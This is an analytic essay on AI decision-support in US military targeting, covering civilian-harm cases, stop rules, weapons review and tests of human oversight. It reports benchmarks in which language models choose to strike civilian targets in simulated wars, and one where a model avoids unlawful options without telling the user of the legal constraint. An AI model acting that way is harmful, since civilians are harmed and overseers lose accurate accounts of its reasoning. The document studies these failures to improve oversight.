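None of these instruments requires a strike planned with decision-support software to wait until someone has resolved a flag. In Foreign Policy In Focus, the political analyst Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", but it would take effect only after an attack. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the Pentagon would suspend the system in comparable missions. An independent review would then examine the data and the approval process, and the public would get an explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares this to an error budget in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions of a service once the service's failures exceed an agreed level.

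Such a rule could not have saved the children in Minab, but it might have protected people later in the campaign. When the military's own assessment first pointed to US forces, most of the campaign's 13,000 targets were still to come, and reviewers could have checked them for other outdated records.

The suspension also might not address the cause. Planners working without Maven would have used the same database, with the same false label, and might have lost software that helps them estimate civilian harm. Suspending strikes that rely on old, unchecked records would be better, whatever software the planners use. Hudson's terms also need definitions. If "comparable missions" meant all strikes on fixed sites, one mistake could halt most of a campaign, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to fabricate evidence of civilian deaths. Officers who wanted to keep the system running might become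 slower to accept real evidence as credible.

A stricter rule would halt an individual strike before the attack while signs of civilian use remained unresolved. The signs would have to conflict with the reason for attacking the building, as a playground and a school website conflict with the label "naval facility". Civilians next door would not trigger the rule, because the proportionality assessment covers them. To resume the strike, an analyst would need new evidence about the building's current use, beyond the existing database entry, and a named officer would have to record that evidence.

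This would mostly enforce the existing duty not to attack a school while the doubt lasts, but for the warehouse it would be stricter than the US manual, which allows attacks despite some doubt.

The burden of these checks depends on how many targets show signs of civilian use. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 fixed sites do, that 12 of the 60 are civilian, and that each check takes half a working day. The checks would take 30 working days, or two days for 15 analysts, and would delay 48 lawful strikes. If four of those targets lost their military value in the meantime, the force would have given up four lawful strikes to avoid 12 mistaken ones. In a dense city where 600 of 1,000 sites show signs of civilian use, the same checks would take 300 working days, and commanders would soon want a general waiver.

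Delay can also lead to deaths if the target threatens troops or other civilians, and enemies could add playgrounds to their depots to trigger a stop rule. These objections rule out a universal rule, but they are much weaker for fixed sites that pose no immediate threat, because a force can keep watching them while it checks. A rule limited to those sites, with an exception for imminent danger, would have covered the school in Minab. But it would have stopped the strike only if the planners' system had received the analyst's 2019 note or searched public sources for the school's website.

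## How human oversight is tested

A rule that officers must act on a flag protects civilians only if the system raises the flag and the officers respond usefully. A military force can test both in advance, but most published tests measure something else.

### Four things a test can measure

A test can measure how accurate the model is, whether the system flags the right cases, whether people respond well to the flags, or whether fewer civilians come to harm. A good result on one of these measures does not show that the result on the next will also be good.

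An accurate model can still fail to flag the cases that a person should review. If software labels 960 of 1,000 buildings correctly but reports 99 per cent confidence in every label, no confidence threshold can separate the 40 mistakes from the correct labels. Testers therefore need to check calibration as well as accuracy.

Even when a system correctly flags an uncertain case, the person reviewing it may make a bad decision. According to CNN, commanders received correct warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike and bypassed them. The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues tested how people respond to a machine's advice, but it used pictures of aircraft rather than target files.

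Better decisions may not reduce harm, because a force may use a faster process to strike more often. If the share of mistaken strikes falls from 2 to 1 per cent while the number of strikes rises from 1,000 to 3,000, mistaken strikes rise from 20 to 30.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a possible case of accurate detection leading to civilian harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

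### Legal review and military testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons before using them, to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The article does not bind the United States, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of US weapons.

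The treaty does not define "means" or "method", so its text does not settle whether decision-support software needs a review. A force that lets software find and rank its targets has arguably changed its method of attack, which would call for a review. However, a target list injures nobody by itself, which suggests that the software is staff equipment, like a map. Requiring a review seems the better reading where the software largely determines what the force strikes, because otherwise the same target-finding code would need a review inside a missile but not at a headquarters.

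A review might still miss the problem with the warehouse, because software that lists an eight-year-old entry as a fuel store is lawful to use if people check the entry. The reviewers would therefore have to examine how staff will use the software. They could approve it on condition that the screen shows the date of the last observation and that staff have ten minutes for each flagged case. They would also need to decide which updates change the software enough to require another review, since Maven changed dozens of times in the months after Minab.

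In military test and evaluation, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specifications, and operational testing has typical users try it under realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but ordinary Pentagon testing also covers software that is not part of a weapon. The deputy secretary of defense has told Pentagon leaders that Maven will become a program of record, an established programme with its own funding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Ordinary testing should therefore apply to Maven more firmly now.

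The findings of such tests depend on what the testers count. The Army exercises are usually cited for their output, with about 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000. A unit could do very well in such an exercise even if nobody had put an outdated record among the targets to see whether the unit would notice it.

### What two DARPA programmes measure

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment that studies how to align algorithms with human decision-makers. One paper from the programme, *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), is about insurance, but similar research uses medical triage, where experts often disagree and there may be no single correct answer.

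*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) gives a model a choice at a field hospital. Six wounded people arrive, and the medic can treat three of them and leave the other three to an inexperienced soldier. The researchers tell the model to decide as someone with a particular trait would, such as high risk aversion, and measure how often it picks the answer that fits. *ALIGN* (2025) does the same with a trait called moral desert. Given a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, its aligned model treats the second person first, on the grounds that this person has more "moral merit".

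These scores measure how well a model imitates a given set of values, not whether it identifies cases that a person should review. A system aligned with a cautious commander might drop the warehouse as a target, while one aligned with a bold commander might propose a strike. Both would score well, but neither commander would learn about the 30 per cent doubt. The method could still help with escalation if developers ran both versions and flagged the cases where their answers differed.

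Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, aims to develop benchmarks for how well autonomous systems follow human ethical norms in military scenarios, and for how ethically difficult the scenarios are. A reliable measure of difficulty would help decide which cases to refer. But the benchmarks are meant for autonomous systems, so they would need adapting for target lists that people review.

### Language models in simulated wars

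Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets three language models choose when they act for governments in a crisis. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds of strike were on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

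| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Strikes on civilian targets breach the rule of distinction, while strikes on dual-use targets may be lawful, depending on the facts. LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than the other models to strike a civilian target at least once, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance. The region made little difference to strikes on civilian targets.

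Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six nations with three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions per run, so even LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes per run was about 1.4 per cent of the maximum. For two of the models, the strikes were concentrated in a minority of runs. Gemini-2.5 made about 27, all in five runs. For each model, runs with any civilian strikes had about five on average. If later strikes tended to follow from earlier ones, referring the case to a person after the first strike could have prevented most of them.

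Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty value based on three past attacks of that kind. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A few civilian strikes could produce much of that rise, because the lowest value for a civilian target (64) is more than twice the highest for a dual-use one (30).

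Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. There was no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often officers would have chosen civilian targets in the same game. The list also labelled civilian sites such as hospitals correctly, so there was no uncertainty about what each target was. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model will attack a target labelled as civilian. It does not test for errors like the one at Minab, where the official record gave the wrong label.

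OpenAI and Google have since released several newer generations of models, so the rates in the table are weak evidence about current ones. But knowledge of the law is not enough. GPT-4o attacked civilian targets in about a third of its simulated wars, yet it tied for first among the 21 models tested in *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), scoring 95.4 per cent on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics.

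*ARMOR 2025* also cannot reward escalation. Every question has three options, and Johns and colleagues count any other response as a refusal, which they treat as a failure. That is fair when the rules give a clear answer, but a model that replied "ask a legal adviser" would get no credit even if a real case called for that.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The share of legally compliant recommendations ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to save memory cut its compliance to 7.5 per cent. A force that tests a model in a data centre and then installs a compressed version in a vehicle should therefore test the compressed version too.

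The leading models' scores should be treated with some caution because the models that came first and second also helped grade the answers. Three language models, all among the nine being tested, did the grading using checklists written by experts in military law.

*WARBENCH* also measured how often the models named the applicable legal constraints. GPT-5.4 Pro complied in 88.5 per cent of cases but named only 84.1 per cent of the constraints, which suggests that it sometimes avoided an unlawful option without telling the user about the legal problem. An officer who then changed the plan could easily reintroduce the problem.

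In a further test, Li and colleagues removed between 20 and 80 per cent of the sentences in each scenario, and the quality of the models' decisions fell sharply. They scored decisions on target selection, resources, timing and the preservation of forces. For referral to a human, it would be more useful to score whether the model noticed the missing information and asked for it. The Vals trials of November 2026 used a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and came closer to testing how a model handles a misleading record. In those trials, the model usually marked the Minab school as a military target.

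### Maven in Somalia

These simulations cannot show what happens to civilians when a force adopts AI. Shabibi tried to find out by comparing Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's image recognition there. The study appeared on Airwars' website and in The Intercept on 18 November 2026, under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

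| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect deadlier ones. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. If it rose from 9 of 64 to 31 of 153, a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

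Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the rules changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The stricter rule therefore applied for about 15 of the 24 months before Maven arrived and for none of the 24 months after. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

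Weak vetting was another possible cause. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, an analyst who worked on strikes in Somalia describes "almost no quality control" on vetting compared with Afghanistan. This may explain why harm was high in Somalia, but it could explain the rise only if vetting had previously been better.

The records may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the second period spans a change in who collected the data.

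The study therefore does not show that AI caused the rise, and Shabibi does not claim it does. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi's main conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is right, but the data could not have revealed a reduction, because even more people might have been killed under the looser rules without Maven. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, which these figures neither support nor refute.

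A better comparison would match strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. That would require records of which strikes used Maven and reliable information about who died. The information about deaths has become harder to get. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia this year, but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

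### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The US military may not always know whether it used AI in a strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One missile struck a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing next to it. Later that month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the night's targets. The military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

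When reporters asked whether AI was to blame, a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. If the military cannot tell, the investigation's finding is weak evidence that AI played no part. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

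In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, whose work on proportionality is similarly critical of AI targeting, says the answer implies that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be inferring too much, because a spokesperson might not have seen the classified records or been allowed to use them. But if the investigators couldn't trace the software's role either, they had no way to learn whether it needed correcting.

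Al-Rawi's death may not have involved any software error. Central Command also said it had found no errors in the vetting or the collateral damage estimate, and a pedestrian can be beside a correctly identified target. A good record would let investigators tell whether Maven had misidentified a car, nobody had seen a pedestrian, or Maven had played no role in the strike.

Blycha and colleagues propose recording who authorised an engagement, as part of a system for linking AI agents' actions to the people legally responsible for them. For decision support, the record would have to start before authorisation. It should include the software version, the sources for the target and their dates, each flag, who saw it, and what that person did next. With such records, a force could also compare strikes planned with and without AI.

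### A test of escalation

A force can test whether its flags work in peacetime by taking the files of a past campaign, adding doubtful cases whose answers the testers know, and having staff work through them. Some files might have an observation date that is eight years old or missing. In others, two sources might conflict, or the decisive note might be in a separate database, as it was before Minab. The staff should not know which cases the testers added. The test should run on a separate copy of the system so that no false target can reach a real strike list.

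Testers should randomly assign whole teams to work with or without flags on the same cases, because an analyst who has seen flags on some targets may treat unflagged ones as safe. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites a medical precedent, a trial across 59 hospitals that compared computer prompts about antibiotics with routine practice. The teams also need realistic deadlines. Half the sessions could allow ten minutes for each flagged case and the other half only 72 seconds, the pace that the Army's 1,000-decision goal implies.

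In the invented results below, ten teams work with flags and ten without. Each team reviews 100 cases, 20 of them doubtful, so each group of ten makes 1,000 reviews.

| Invented result | With flags | Without flags |
|---|---|---|
| Missed doubts (doubtful cases with no flag) | 50 of 200 | Not applicable |
| Needless flags (on sound targets) | 120 of 800 | Not applicable |
| Overridden warnings (on doubtful cases) | 30 of 150 | Not applicable |
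| Caught among the 150 cases the system can flag | 120 | 75 |
| Caught among the 50 it misses | 10 | 25 |
| Doubtful cases approved | 70 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Sound targets held back | 80 of 800 | 40 of 800 |

The flags help overall, since teams with flags approve 30 fewer doubtful cases than teams without them. But of the 50 doubtful cases that the system fails to flag, the teams with flags catch only 10, while the teams without flags catch 25. The testers would not have seen this loss without a comparison group. The teams with flags also hold back 40 more sound targets, which may matter much more for missile launchers that are about to move than for fixed sites.

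Each of the three types of error has a different remedy. Developers can reduce missed doubts by adding a check, such as a search of the second database, and reduce needless flags by changing a threshold. If staff override too many correct flags, commanders should compare the ten-minute sessions with the 72-second ones. More of these overrides in the short sessions would suggest that staff lack time, while equal numbers in both would suggest that the flags are unclear or that staff don't believe them. Overriding a needless flag is the right decision, so testers should not count it as an error.

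Doubtful cases will probably be rarer in real work than in the test, so a larger share of the flags will be needless. In the test, 56 per cent of flags are correct, but if only 2 per cent of targets were doubtful, the figure would fall to 9 per cent. Staff who did well in the test might soon start to ignore the flags. Some test sessions should therefore last several shifts and contain very few doubtful cases.

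Legal doubts need a different score, because lawyers may reasonably disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive. Testers can record whether the case reached a commander and a legal adviser, how long that took, and whether both had the relevant facts. Commanders should also take part in the exercise, because a test that ends when an analyst raises a concern would miss the kind of failure that CNN's sources described at Minab.
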